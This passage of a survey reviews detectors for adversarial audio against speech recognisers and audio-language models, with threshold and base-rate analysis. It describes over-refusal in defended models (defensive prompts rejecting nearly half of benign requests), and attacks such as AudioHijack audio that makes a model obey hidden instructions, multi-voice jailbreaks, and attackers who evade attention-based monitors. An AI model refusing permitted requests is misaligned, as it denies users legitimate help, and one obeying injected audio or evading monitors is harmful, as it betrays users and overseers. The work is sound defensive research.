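Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, measured the gap between the two highest logits in DeepSpeech. The gaps clustered around 4 to 6 in attacked recordings, while in benign ones they were more spread out and went up to about 10. A gap of 5 already makes the top output 148 times as probable as the second, so both kinds of recording can look almost certain on the probability scale. The difference between them is easier to find in the logits.

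Park and colleagues use the gap by adding random noise to every logit, decoding the result, and comparing the transcript with the original. They do this four times and flag the audio if the average character error rate exceeds 60%. The method resembles WaveGuard's but alters the recogniser's scores instead of the sound, so the network runs once and only the decoding is repeated.

We can work out roughly why this separates the two groups. The noise has a standard deviation of 3, so the difference between two noisy logits has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.24. Noise of this size reverses a gap of 5 about 12% of the time and a gap of 10 less than 1% of the time. Over the hundreds of frames in a sentence, a 12% reversal rate produces gibberish, while a rate below 1% produces a few spelling mistakes.

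The real rates are higher, because any other letter can overtake the top-scoring one. Park and colleagues estimated a 40–45% chance of a change in attacked recordings. For benign speech they give 2% and 24%, with the higher figure presumably for speech played through a loudspeaker. If so, playback alone would remove much of the safety margin for benign recordings. The false-alarm rate also depends on the settings. On 100 benign development clips, the chosen setting flagged 3%, while a noise level of 4 with a slightly higher alarm threshold flagged 16%.

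The results on over-the-air attacks are the strongest part of the paper. Park and colleagues played 500 attacked and 500 benign clips through a loudspeaker half a metre from a phone in a small room. Because both kinds of clip were played aloud, a detector could not score well just by recognising playback, as it could on Wang and colleagues' dataset. Park and colleagues also tested published recordings from a second attack, Metamorph, but with only 16 attacked and 4 benign clips.

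| Method | Benign clips flagged, of 500 | Attacks missed, of 500 | Metamorph attacks missed, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filtering | 0 | 493 | 16 |
| Transcribing the first half separately | 27 | 294 | 11 |
| Transcribing the first four-fifths separately | 3 | 306 | 9 |
| Adding echoes | 10 | 53 | 7 |
| Logit noising | 3 | 7 | 1 |

Random filtering caught nearly all attacks delivered as files but failed almost completely against attacks played aloud, because an attack that survives playback will usually survive a filter too. Adding noise to the logits still worked, apparently because an attack can survive changes in the sound without a wide margin between logits.

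Park and colleagues chose their settings partly on examples of the same over-the-air attack, which makes the 1.4% miss rate somewhat optimistic. They used one room, one old version of DeepSpeech and audiobook speech, and they left testing against attackers who know about the method for future work. They expect the method to work on other recognisers, but that seems less certain for recognisers with a decoder, where each token depends on the text so far, because one changed token could alter the rest of a benign sentence.

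### Activations, boundaries and training history

The logits come from the last layer of the network. The earlier layers consist of many nodes, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, look for groups of nodes that are more active than usual. For each node, they calculate the share of benign background clips that activated it at least as strongly as the new recording does. A small share means an unusually high activation. If k nodes all have shares of at most α, the group scores

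k · ln(1/α)

and the detector uses the highest score of any group. The score can be high because a few nodes are extremely active or because many are moderately so.

With the best layer of DeepSpeech, the AUC was 0.973 on Common Voice and 0.982 on LibriSpeech. The other layers ranged from 0.038 to 0.903. An AUC of 0.038 means that the attacked recordings nearly always looked more normal than the benign ones, which would mislead anyone who didn't expect the reversal. Akinwande and colleagues don't explain how to choose the layer without examples of attacks. The best layer of Lingvo reached only 0.755 against the attack that hides under louder sounds.

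Another approach examines the model's decision boundaries, the points at which a change in the input changes the output. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems Using Decision Boundary Patterns* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that extracts features from these boundaries and looks for anomalies. It caught all 150 targeted attacks on each of two recognisers, DeepSpeech and DeepSpeech2. It also caught 80% and 86%, respectively, of one kind of untargeted attack, and 57% and 22% of another that uses a much simpler method.

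Zong and colleagues also separated the benign clips by how well the recogniser had transcribed them, which few other papers do. With DeepSpeech2, the detector raised false alarms on 2 of 150 correctly transcribed clips, 12 of 150 wrongly transcribed clips and 8 of 150 noisy clips. With DeepSpeech, the numbers were 4, 6 and 9. The samples are small, but the DeepSpeech2 results are consistent with the worry that a detector will flag people whose speech the recogniser already transcribes badly.

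*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents TRAIT, a detector that keeps the version of the model produced after each pass through the training data. Developers normally discard all but one of these versions. TRAIT runs a new recording through every version and measures how far each output differs from the final model's answer. For benign recordings, these differences follow a typical pattern over the course of training, while adversarial recordings tend to produce a different pattern. A classifier trained only on benign patterns then flags outliers.

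Gao and colleagues tested TRAIT mostly on images, but also on recordings of spoken digits. With the false positive rate preset to 0.5%, it detected more than 97% of the adversarial recordings from each of six white-box attacks. However, choosing between ten digits is a much simpler task than transcribing sentences. The benign examples used to train the classifier were also ones that the model had classified correctly, so unusual voices may be underrepresented. Because the digit model had 50 training passes, each recording has to go through about 50 models instead of one, which would be hard to justify for a large recogniser.

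### When there is no transcript

Audio-language models give open-ended replies, so a different answer to slightly altered audio is weak evidence of an attack. Chen and colleagues looked for better evidence in tests on their own attack, AudioHijack. Its perturbation imitates room echo and is designed to make the model follow the attacker's instruction whatever the user asks.

| Evidence | Result |
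|---|---|
| The model's check of its own answer | 28% of attacks caught, 4% false positive rate |
| Change in the logits when part of the audio is masked | AUC 0.71–0.85, equal error rate 21–36% |
| Change in the logits after four of WaveGuard's alterations | AUC below 0.6 |
| Attention weights | Precision 98%, true positive rate 93% |
| Attention weights, informed attacker | Precision 90%, true positive rate 69% |

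For the self-check, Chen and colleagues showed the model its own reply and asked whether the reply fitted the user's instruction. The check almost never caught attacks that made the model claim it couldn't hear the audio or refuse to help, because such replies look like ordinary failures. It caught more attacks when the reply was openly malicious. Warning the model with examples of injected instructions in its prompt lowered the success rate of most kinds of attack by less than seven percentage points.

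The masking test hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the model's output distribution changes. It adds up the divergence in both directions:

D = D(x‖m(x)) + D(m(x)‖x)

where x stands for the output before masking and m(x) for the output after it. Even at the best setting, a threshold that made the two kinds of error equal would flag 21% of benign recordings and miss 21% of attacks. A voice assistant that treated one request in five as an attack would be close to unusable.

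Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to overconfidence. The model assigned such high probability to the attacker's output that hiding some of the audio made little difference. DistriBlock assumes the opposite, that an attack leaves the model uncertain. The likely reason for the difference is that AudioHijack has to override whatever the user says, which takes a wider margin than changing the transcript of a single clip. A detector that flags only uncertain outputs might therefore rate these recordings as safer than benign ones. A model's uncertainty under attack seems to depend more on how strongly the attacker has optimized the audio than on anything inherent in adversarial audio.

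WaveGuard's alterations did even worse. Chen and colleagues had no transcript, so they had to compare logits instead of character error rates, and they suggest that logits fluctuate too much for a reliable comparison. They also think the alterations fail to remove a perturbation shaped like an echo. But the test left out mel inversion, so it doesn't show that WaveGuard's strongest version would do poorly.

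The best evidence came from attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to each new token. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. For every head, Chen and colleagues subtracted the weight on the user's request from the weight on the audio file. AudioHijack consistently shifted attention towards the file, and a simple linear classifier could separate most attacked recordings from benign ones.

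If half the recordings in the test were adversarial, the figures in the table imply a false positive rate of about 2% with the ordinary attacker and 8% with the informed one. The informed attacker shifted attention less, which lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points. That seems worthwhile for the attacker, since the share of attacks that escaped detection rose from 7% to 31%.

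Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on examples of the attack it then had to detect, so how well it detects other attacks is an open question. It also needs the user's request to be clearly separate from the audio file, as when someone types "summarise this meeting" and attaches a recording. It is less clear what to subtract when the user speaks the request in the same recording, perhaps with a television on in the background. Some ordinary tasks, such as transcribing a long interview, should also draw most of the model's attention to the file, and false alarms may be most likely on these tasks.

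### A perturbation is different from a harmful request

Someone who wants to misuse an audio-language model can simply ask for something dangerous in a clear voice. That isn't adversarial audio, so a perturbation detector should stay silent. Many recent defences look for harmful requests instead. These invented cases show what an ideal detector of each kind would do:

| Recording | Perturbation detector | Harmful-request detector |
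|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a soup recipe | – | – |
| A user asks plainly for help with a crime | – | alarm |
| Music altered so that the model claims the file is empty | alarm | – |
| Speech altered so that the model agrees to help with a crime | alarm | alarm |

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model answer a request it should refuse. Some audio jailbreaks use perturbations, but others rely on role-play, unusual accents or several speakers. Good results against jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that a defence would detect the altered music in the third row.

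Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS, which detects harmful requests from a model's internal states. To find out why jailbreaks succeed, they first trained a simple classifier on each layer of six audio-language models to separate harmful requests that the model had answered from benign ones. The middle layers contained enough information to tell the two apart, but the probability of starting a refusal stayed close to zero in the later layers, so that information had little effect on the reply.

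AEGIS connects the two. A small network reads one of the middle layers and produces a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, AEGIS adjusts the later layers:

h ← h + α · g · B(A(h))

Here h is a layer's internal state, A and B are small trained matrices that push the model towards refusing, and α sets how strongly they push. AEGIS increases α until the model refuses. The original model stays unchanged, so a request with a low score gets the usual answer.

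Across the six models and three jailbreak collections, AEGIS cut the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues left one collection out of training and tested on it, 2.6% of answers were unsafe on average. This suggests the risk score reflects more than the style of particular jailbreaks. However, they did not test AEGIS against attackers who target it.

The defense raised the average refusal rate for benign requests by 6.3 percentage points, from 16.9% to about 23%, which Liao and colleagues call marginal. Voxtral Small, one of the six models, went from refusing 3.2% to 10.9%. The requests came from XSTest, a collection designed to expose exaggerated caution, so everyday requests should be refused less often, but the increase is still large enough to annoy users.

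The risk score does limit the increase in refusals of benign requests. When Liao and colleagues applied the adjustment to every request on Qwen2-Audio, these refusals rose by 21.9 points. When they used the risk score to decide when to intervene, the rise was 5.3 points. A rival method that also steers the model's internal states raised refusals by 41.6 points and still left 27% of answers unsafe on one collection.

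*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures the same trade-off for two defences that don't need access to a model's internal states. The defences are VoiceShield, a separate classifier that screens the audio before the model answers, and a prompt that tells the model to be careful. The study tested ten open-source models on 100 harmful and 100 benign requests.

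| Defence | Benign requests refused | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered when tried in up to 20 voices | Average over six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.1% | 45.8% | 24.5% |
| VoiceShield | 30.7% | 4.4% | 44.1% | 16.5% |
| Defensive prompt | 46.1% | 0.3% | 9.8% | 6.4% |

The average covers plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. One of the five repeats the request in up to 20 voices that differ in accent, age, emotion and speaking rate, and it succeeds if the model answers any of them. This attack has no fitted perturbation to detect, and each attempt alone may sound like an ordinary person talking. VoiceShield barely affected it, but cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%. It added only 0.14 seconds to each request.

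The defensive prompt protected much better on average, but with it the models refused nearly half of the benign requests. A benign refusal rate overstates the false positive rate because it includes requests that the undefended model would have refused anyway. Subtracting those leaves 13.6 extra refusals per 100 benign requests for VoiceShield and 29 for the prompt. The benign requests cover similar topics to the harmful ones, so the rates for everyday questions are probably lower.

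Synthetic voices could shift the error in the opposite direction. Feng and colleagues generated all their requests with text-to-speech, and Liao and colleagues did the same for the benign requests in their test. Clean synthetic speech is among the easiest inputs for an audio-language model. If a synthetic accent or emotion can change whether a model answers a harmful request, a real accent on a bad phone line might also change whether it refuses a harmless one. Neither experiment measured that effect.

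## How is a detector measured, and where should its threshold sit?

Detection papers report AUCs, equal error rates, accuracies, or the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. These measures can rank the same detectors differently. To set a threshold, an operator also needs to know how rare attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, which no laboratory test can measure.

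### The ROC curve

At each threshold, a detector has one true positive rate and one false positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The three thresholds tried on the ten invented recordings in the first section give three points on such a curve.

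Every curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points out that a rule broad enough to catch every target can also flag things that aren't targets. Flagging recordings at random gives a point on the diagonal between the two corners, because it flags the same share of attacks and benign clips.

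The AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the share of pairs, each with one adversarial and one benign recording, in which the adversarial one scores higher. For the invented recordings, this happens in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. Their equal error rate is 20%, because a threshold of 0.5 flags one of the five benign recordings and misses one of the five adversarial ones.

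A service that flagged 20% of its benign recordings would soon have no customers, so operators mostly care about the far left of the curve. AUC says very little about that part. Here are two more invented detectors, with straight lines joining the points on each curve:

| False positive rate | Attacks caught by detector A | Attacks caught by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 60% | 82% |
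| 5% | 95% | 84% |
| 20% | 100% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **AUC** | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| **Equal error rate** | 5% | 13% |

Detector A has the better AUC and the better equal error rate, but at a 0.1% false positive rate it catches one-eighth as many attacks as detector B. The AUC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range, so a detector's performance there can change its AUC by at most 0.001.

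This also happens with real detectors. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* compares its neural vocoder with two versions of Griffin-Lim, an older method that rebuilds a waveform by estimating the missing phase. One version starts from a linear spectrogram, which has evenly spaced frequencies, and the other from a mel spectrogram. These are the results for a medium-strength attack:

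| Method | AUC | Caught at a 5% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural vocoder | 0.991 | 97.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Griffin-Lim, linear | 0.959 | 84.6% | 70.6% | 44.7% |
| Griffin-Lim, mel | 0.954 | 85.4% | 75.0% | 59.7% |

The linear version had a slightly higher AUC than the mel version but caught far fewer attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate. Against the weakest attack, the linear version was ahead at a 5% false positive rate, about level at 1%, and behind at 0.1%, where it caught 34% of attacks and the mel version caught 41%. The neural vocoder did best on every measure, so the choice of measure doesn't always matter, but readers can't tell from the AUCs alone whether it does.

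Research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data, has had the same problem. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, and finds that most earlier attacks do poorly by that standard. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds a partial AUC, which covers only the low end of the false positive range, and treats the full AUC as supplementary. A partial AUC should be less sensitive to chance than a rate measured at one threshold, because it depends on many thresholds.

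### What a small benign test can prove

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n benign clips. If its real false positive rate is p, and the clips are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

MEH-FEST's 0 false alarms in 120 clips give a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/120), or about 2.5%.

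If an event hasn't occurred in n trials, dividing 3 by n gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its rate without a calculator. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

To support a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 clips and no false alarms. With one false alarm it needs about 4,700 clips, and with two about 6,300. A detector is likely to pass the 3,000-clip test only if its real rate is well below 0.1%. It would pass 5% of the time if its real rate were exactly 0.1%, and about 75% of the time if the rate were 0.01%.

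The same method gives upper limits for several detectors from earlier sections:

| Test | Benign clips | False alarms | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues, mel inversion | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Chen, MEH-FEST | 120 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Park and colleagues, logit noising | 500 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues, three extra recognisers | 2,400 | 1 | 0.2% |

Zero false alarms in 100 clips is therefore weaker evidence of a low false alarm rate than one false alarm in 2,400. None of the four tests supports a claim of a 0.1% false alarm rate.

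These limits also assume that the clips are independent. Chen drew his test clips at random from 600 recordings by only nine speakers, and five of those speakers provided 500 of the recordings. Clips by one speaker often share a microphone, a room and a voice, so they tend to get similar scores. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of clips by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of clips per speaker and ρ measures how alike those clips are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Chen's test had about 13 clips per speaker. With an illustrative ρ of 0.2, his 120 clips would be worth about 35 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to about 8%. If every speaker either always or never set off the alarm, there would be only nine independent results, and the limit would be 28%.

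### When attacks are rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = b · TPR / (b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR)

Suppose one recording in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. A service with a million requests a day would receive 10 attacks and catch nearly all of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

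Setting the precision to one half shows what it would take for half the alarms to be real:

FPR = b · TPR / (1 − b) ≈ 0.00001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.001%

To support a claim of 0.001%, a test would need about 300,000 benign clips without a single false alarm.

This table shows the precision of a detector that catches 99% of attacks:

| Base rate | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in most tests | 99% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
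| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

Axelsson worked through this problem for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site whose computers write a million log entries a day, with two attempted break-ins that each affect ten entries, for a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even a detector that caught every affected entry would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic true positive rate of 70%, 58% of alarms would still be real, so catching fewer attacks made little difference. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 cut precision to about 2%. He compared this requirement with published results and found that several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

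He assumed people would tolerate at most half of all alarms being false, and he considered that limit generous. Studies of operators in power stations, in paper mills and on ships suggested that most would already have lost faith in the alarm at that rate. No one had run such experiments with network security staff, so the exact limit was a guess, but it is hard to imagine anyone carefully checking 10,000 voice recordings a day to find ten attacks.

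Nobody seems to have published a measured base rate for adversarial audio in real traffic. Researchers who study detection generate their own attacks, so their papers don't measure how often real ones occur. Axelsson had trouble finding figures even for ordinary computer break-ins and had to assume a number. The rate of 1 in 100,000 used here is also an assumption, and the real rate could easily be far lower for a music player or far higher for a bank during a targeted campaign.

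An operator can't simply count alarms to find out. If a is the share of recordings that set off the alarm, then

b = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose 1% of recordings set off the alarm, and the operator knows only that the false positive rate is between 0.9% and 1%. The base rate of attacks could then be anything from zero to about 1 in 1,000. To narrow that range, someone would have to investigate a sample of the alarms, and at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 alarms would contain about one attack. A successful attack may leave nothing suspicious in the transcript, so investigators would need to keep the audio and listen to it or test it again.

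Combining several alarms could help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for responding. As a rough illustration, suppose a caller makes three requests, all attacks or all benign, and each sets off an alarm. If the errors were independent, the probability of an attack would rise from 0.1% after one alarm to 9% after two and 91% after three. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a cheap microphone that causes one false alarm will probably cause another on the next request, making a benign caller look more and more like an attacker.

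### The cost of each mistake

The best threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed attack, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. For a recording x, the expected cost of flagging it is C_false times the probability that it is benign. The expected cost of letting it through is C_miss times the probability that it is adversarial. The operator should therefore flag it when

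C_miss · P(adversarial | x) > C_false · P(benign | x)

Bayes' theorem turns these probabilities into something a detector can estimate. The likelihood ratio, L(x), is how many times more probable the evidence in x is if the recording is adversarial than if it is benign. Then

P(adversarial | x) / P(benign | x) = L(x) · b / (1 − b)

Combining the two lines gives the rule. Flag the recording when

L(x) > (C_false / C_miss) · (1 − b) / b

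If one recording in 100,000 is an attack, benign recordings outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one, so flagging a recording requires extremely strong evidence unless a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

When someone requests a song, a false alarm makes them repeat the request, and a missed attack plays the wrong song. For a bank transfer, a false alarm leads to a phone call with an employee, and a missed attack loses $10,000. The costs in both examples are invented. The last two rows use a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and the detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

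| | Music request | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $0.05 | $5 |
| Cost of a missed attack | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 50,000 | 50 |
| Cost per million requests without a detector | $1 | $100,000 |
| Cost per million requests with the detector | $500 | $51,000 |

An alarm from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01, or 99. That is enough for the bank but far too low for the music service, which should switch the detector off. The bank saves $49,000 per million transfers even though 999 in 1,000 alarms are false, because 1,000 phone calls cost half as much as one successful theft. A detector with low precision can therefore still be useful, but not if people have to judge each alarm and stop taking them seriously. This is a good reason to make the response automatic, such as asking every flagged caller for a PIN.

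The rule also determines where on the ROC curve a detector should operate. If a detector's score rises with the likelihood ratio, the slope of the curve at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio there. The operator should lower the threshold as long as the slope is above the required value. With the bank's required value of 50, detector A from the earlier table should run at a 1% false positive rate, and detector B at 0.1%. At these rates, detector A would cost the bank $90,000 per million transfers and detector B $25,000, even though detector A has the higher AUC.

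Running detector A at its equal error rate would cost $255,000, more than twice as much as having no detector. The equal error rate is a reasonable summary of a curve, but it is a bad place to set the threshold when attacks are rare, because it gives the two error rates equal weight. That weighting would be optimal only if the costs exactly offset the difference in how common attacks and benign recordings are, which is unlikely.

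Few operators can apply the cost rule exactly, because they don't know the base rate and would need examples of the attacks they will face to estimate likelihood ratios. *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* (2023) describes a common alternative, also used for the neural-codec detector, which is to choose a false positive rate and set the threshold on benign recordings alone. A bank that can check 100 of a million daily transfers would choose 0.01%. The cost rule is still useful for deciding whether that rate is sensible, or whether to have a detector at all.

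Choosing such a strict threshold requires a lot of benign audio. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, only one benign recording in 10,000 scores above the threshold, so 100 clips are far too few to show where it should be. The right threshold also changes with the audio. Pizarro and colleagues set a 1% target, but the method that transcribes part of a clip separately had a false positive rate of 9% with their Italian recogniser. They also required each threshold to catch at least half the attacks, and no threshold may have met both conditions.

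### Flaws in published tests

Most published tests use about as many attacks as benign clips. Hussain and colleagues used 100 of each, as did Pizarro and colleagues. This balance doesn't affect true and false positive rates, but it makes accuracy and precision look much better than they would be in service. Rajaratnam and Kalita's combined noise-flooding detector had a precision of 91.8% on a nearly balanced test set. With one attack per 100,000 recordings, its precision would be about 0.01%, meaning about one alarm in 8,500 would be real. Accuracy is meaningless at that base rate, because a detector that never raises an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

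Balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, doesn't solve the problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), about software that looks for early signs of oesophageal cancer, warns that a detector can score well on balanced accuracy and still raise a prohibitive number of false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ordinary AUC for much the same reason and measures performance against the share of detections that are false. That share is closer to what an operator experiences, but calculating it for adversarial audio requires assuming a base rate.

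The benign clips often come from a single collection. Chen used only LibriSpeech, and Hussain and colleagues used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own equipment. Pizarro and colleagues did better by using several collections and testing noisy versions of the clips. Axelsson noticed a similar weakness in a large test of network detectors for DARPA, the US military research agency. When the testers introduced new attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. He suspected this was because the ordinary traffic had stayed the same, so the test did not expose detectors whose model of normal behaviour was too narrow.

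Choosing a threshold on the test data is a subtler problem. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* sets each threshold so that exactly the chosen share of benign test recordings exceeds it. The 0.1% false-alarm rate in its results was therefore fixed in advance, and the paper doesn't measure the rate on new recordings. Its test has 37,720 trials, so chance alone should not change the rate much, although the trials are not fully independent because each is a pair of recordings and the same recording can appear in several pairs. A different microphone could change the rate much more. Tao and colleagues went further by choosing a separate threshold for each attack.

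Hussain and colleagues avoided this mistake for their thresholds, which they chose on 50 separate benign and adversarial examples. They also tried different strengths for most of their alterations and kept the best, but they don't mention using separate data for that search. Their results held up on three other attacks, so any bias from this is probably small. Chen also separated his clips, using 480 to set the threshold and 120 to test it. However, the random split put the same speakers in both groups, so the test gives little evidence of how the threshold would work for a speaker outside the original nine.

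Many tests also count attacks that failed. The echo-resistant attack in the WaveGuard experiments succeeded on only 47 of 100 recordings, but Hussain and colleagues included all 100 when they measured detection. For most of their alterations this makes no difference, because the detector classified every clip correctly. With quantisation, it was 95% accurate, so it misclassified 10 of 200 clips. If all 10 were successful attacks, it caught only 37 of the 47, or 79%. The true figure is probably higher, but the published results don't rule out 79%.

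Counting failed attacks can also make a detector look worse. The only adversarial recording that MEH-FEST missed had failed to fool the speaker-verification system, so Chen could fairly say that it caught every successful attack. A paper can easily report detection rates for both all attacks and successful attacks.

A large number of attacked recordings may come from very few originals. Chen made 1,872 adversarial recordings against the GMM systems by attacking 100 clips from four speakers at four strengths on five versions of the verifier. These recordings provide good evidence about those clips but much less about other voices.

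Researchers have good reason to keep the number of attacks small, because attacks are slow to generate. Chen's set with the smallest perturbations took 99 hours on a 16-core machine, and Pizarro and colleagues limited their clips to five seconds because attacking a longer one can take up to an hour. Benign clips don't have to be generated, and MEH-FEST could process 300,000 of them in about 17 minutes. At five seconds each, they would total about 420 hours of speech, less than half of LibriSpeech. That much speech is easy to find, but it is harder to find enough different speakers, rooms and microphones to represent the people who will use the service.

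## Which natural recordings set off false alarms, and what can be done about them?

In most tests, researchers count the benign clips that a detector flags but don't examine which ones they are. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) examined these clips in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*. Their detector is the ensemble of compression and filtering tests that performed about as well as noise flooding. It protects a small model that recognises ten spoken commands.

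### Clips that the model mishears

The ensemble has six tests. Each alters the clip, runs the model again, and votes for an attack if the recognised word changes. Four compress the sound, using MP3, AAC and two formats made for internet calls, Speex and Opus. The fifth removes frequencies outside the range of speech, and the sixth shifts the sound between stereo channels and makes it 1% longer.

The version that Rajaratnam and colleagues rated best raises the alarm after two votes. On a test set of 900 adversarial and 900 benign clips, it caught 91.2% of attacks with a precision of 93.5%. These figures imply that it caught 821 attacks and raised about 878 alarms, so about 57 benign clips, or 6.3%, set off false alarms.

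The same calculation works for the other versions:

| Method | Attacks caught | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency filter alone | 40.6% | 97.3% | 1.1% |
| Speex alone | 88.5% | 93.7% | 6.0% |
| Three votes out of six | 88.1% | 96.1% | 3.6% |
| Two votes out of six | 91.2% | 93.5% | 6.3% |
| Best trained classifier | 94.4% | 88.3% | 12.5% |
| Largest change in the model's outputs | 92.4% | 76.9% | 27.8% |

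Requiring two votes instead of three caught 28 more attacks and added 25 false alarms. Rajaratnam and colleagues preferred two votes because they weighted precision and the true positive rate equally. When attacks are rare, requiring three would usually be better.

The voting results also show that the tests tend to fail on the same clips. If the six tests made independent errors, three or more would wrongly flag the same benign clip about 0.1% of the time, but the actual rate was roughly thirty times higher. For some benign clips, the result seems to change under almost any alteration.

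Many of these were clips that the model had misrecognised. It recognised the right word in only 40.4% of the benign clips that the ensemble flagged, compared with 92.7% of the others. Combined with the count of 57 false alarms, these figures imply that the ensemble flagged about 35% of misrecognised clips and 3% of correctly recognised ones. Zong and colleagues' results for DeepSpeech2 follow the same pattern.

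Misheard speech probably sets off false alarms because the system was often choosing between two almost equally likely options. A small change in the audio can reverse that choice, whether it comes from an attacker or from mumbling. Some of these false alarms are less harmful, because in six out of ten cases the system was about to obey the wrong command, and asking the speaker to repeat themselves would have helped. But people the system often mishears will also be flagged as possible attackers more often.

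### How equipment and voices imitate an attack

Whether an unusual recording sets off an alarm depends on what the detector measures. These are predictions from how the methods work, since published tests cover only a few of the conditions:

| Benign condition | Test of high-frequency energy in pauses | Test of transcripts or probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hissy microphone | More false alarms | More false alarms if the hiss masks the speech |
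| Telephone line | Misses attacks | More false alarms if the recogniser learned from wider-band audio |
| Noise suppression | Misses attacks | More false alarms if it damages consonants |
| Strong room echo | More false alarms on short clips | More false alarms |
| Lost data packets | Misses attacks if the gaps are silent | More false alarms |
| Unfamiliar accent, child's voice or speech impairment | Little effect | More false alarms |

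A test of energy in pauses is therefore affected mostly by people's equipment, while tests that rely on the recogniser are also affected by how people speak. A trained classifier can go wrong for either reason. Nielsen and Tan's results for kitchen and bus noise illustrate the errors that come from equipment and surroundings.

Phones and meeting software often suppress noise by turning down or muting the sound between words. This removes the evidence that MEH-FEST measures, and it could also cause errors in trained classifiers. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* that the output of trained synthetic speech detectors depends strongly on silent intervals. If classifiers for adversarial audio also depend on these intervals, a software update that changes the silence could change their false positive rate.

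Very short commands can also cause false alarms. A tightly trimmed clip of the word "six" may have no quiet moment for MEH-FEST to measure, and in a room with a strong echo, the first "s" can still be fading when the next sound starts.

Accents and unusual voices affect detectors through the recogniser. A recogniser trained on few speakers with a particular accent may assign two words almost the same probability, so its probabilities are flatter and a mild alteration can change which word it outputs. Noise has a similar effect, although DistriBlock's results on noisy speech suggest that less certain output doesn't always lead to many more false alarms.

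The choice of alteration can cause more false alarms for particular groups. Children's shorter vocal tracts shift the resonances of their speech upwards, so WaveGuard's resampling should remove more useful sound from their speech than from an adult's. Linear prediction removes the pitch of the voice. People can understand English without pitch, as when it is whispered, but Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so Mandarin transcripts would probably be less stable.

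### Testing a defence by accent, age and gender

Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023), in *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, compared false alarms between groups of speakers. This appears to be the only published comparison of this kind for defences against adversarial audio. They used small models that recognise single words and two methods that refuse to answer when a recording looks suspicious.

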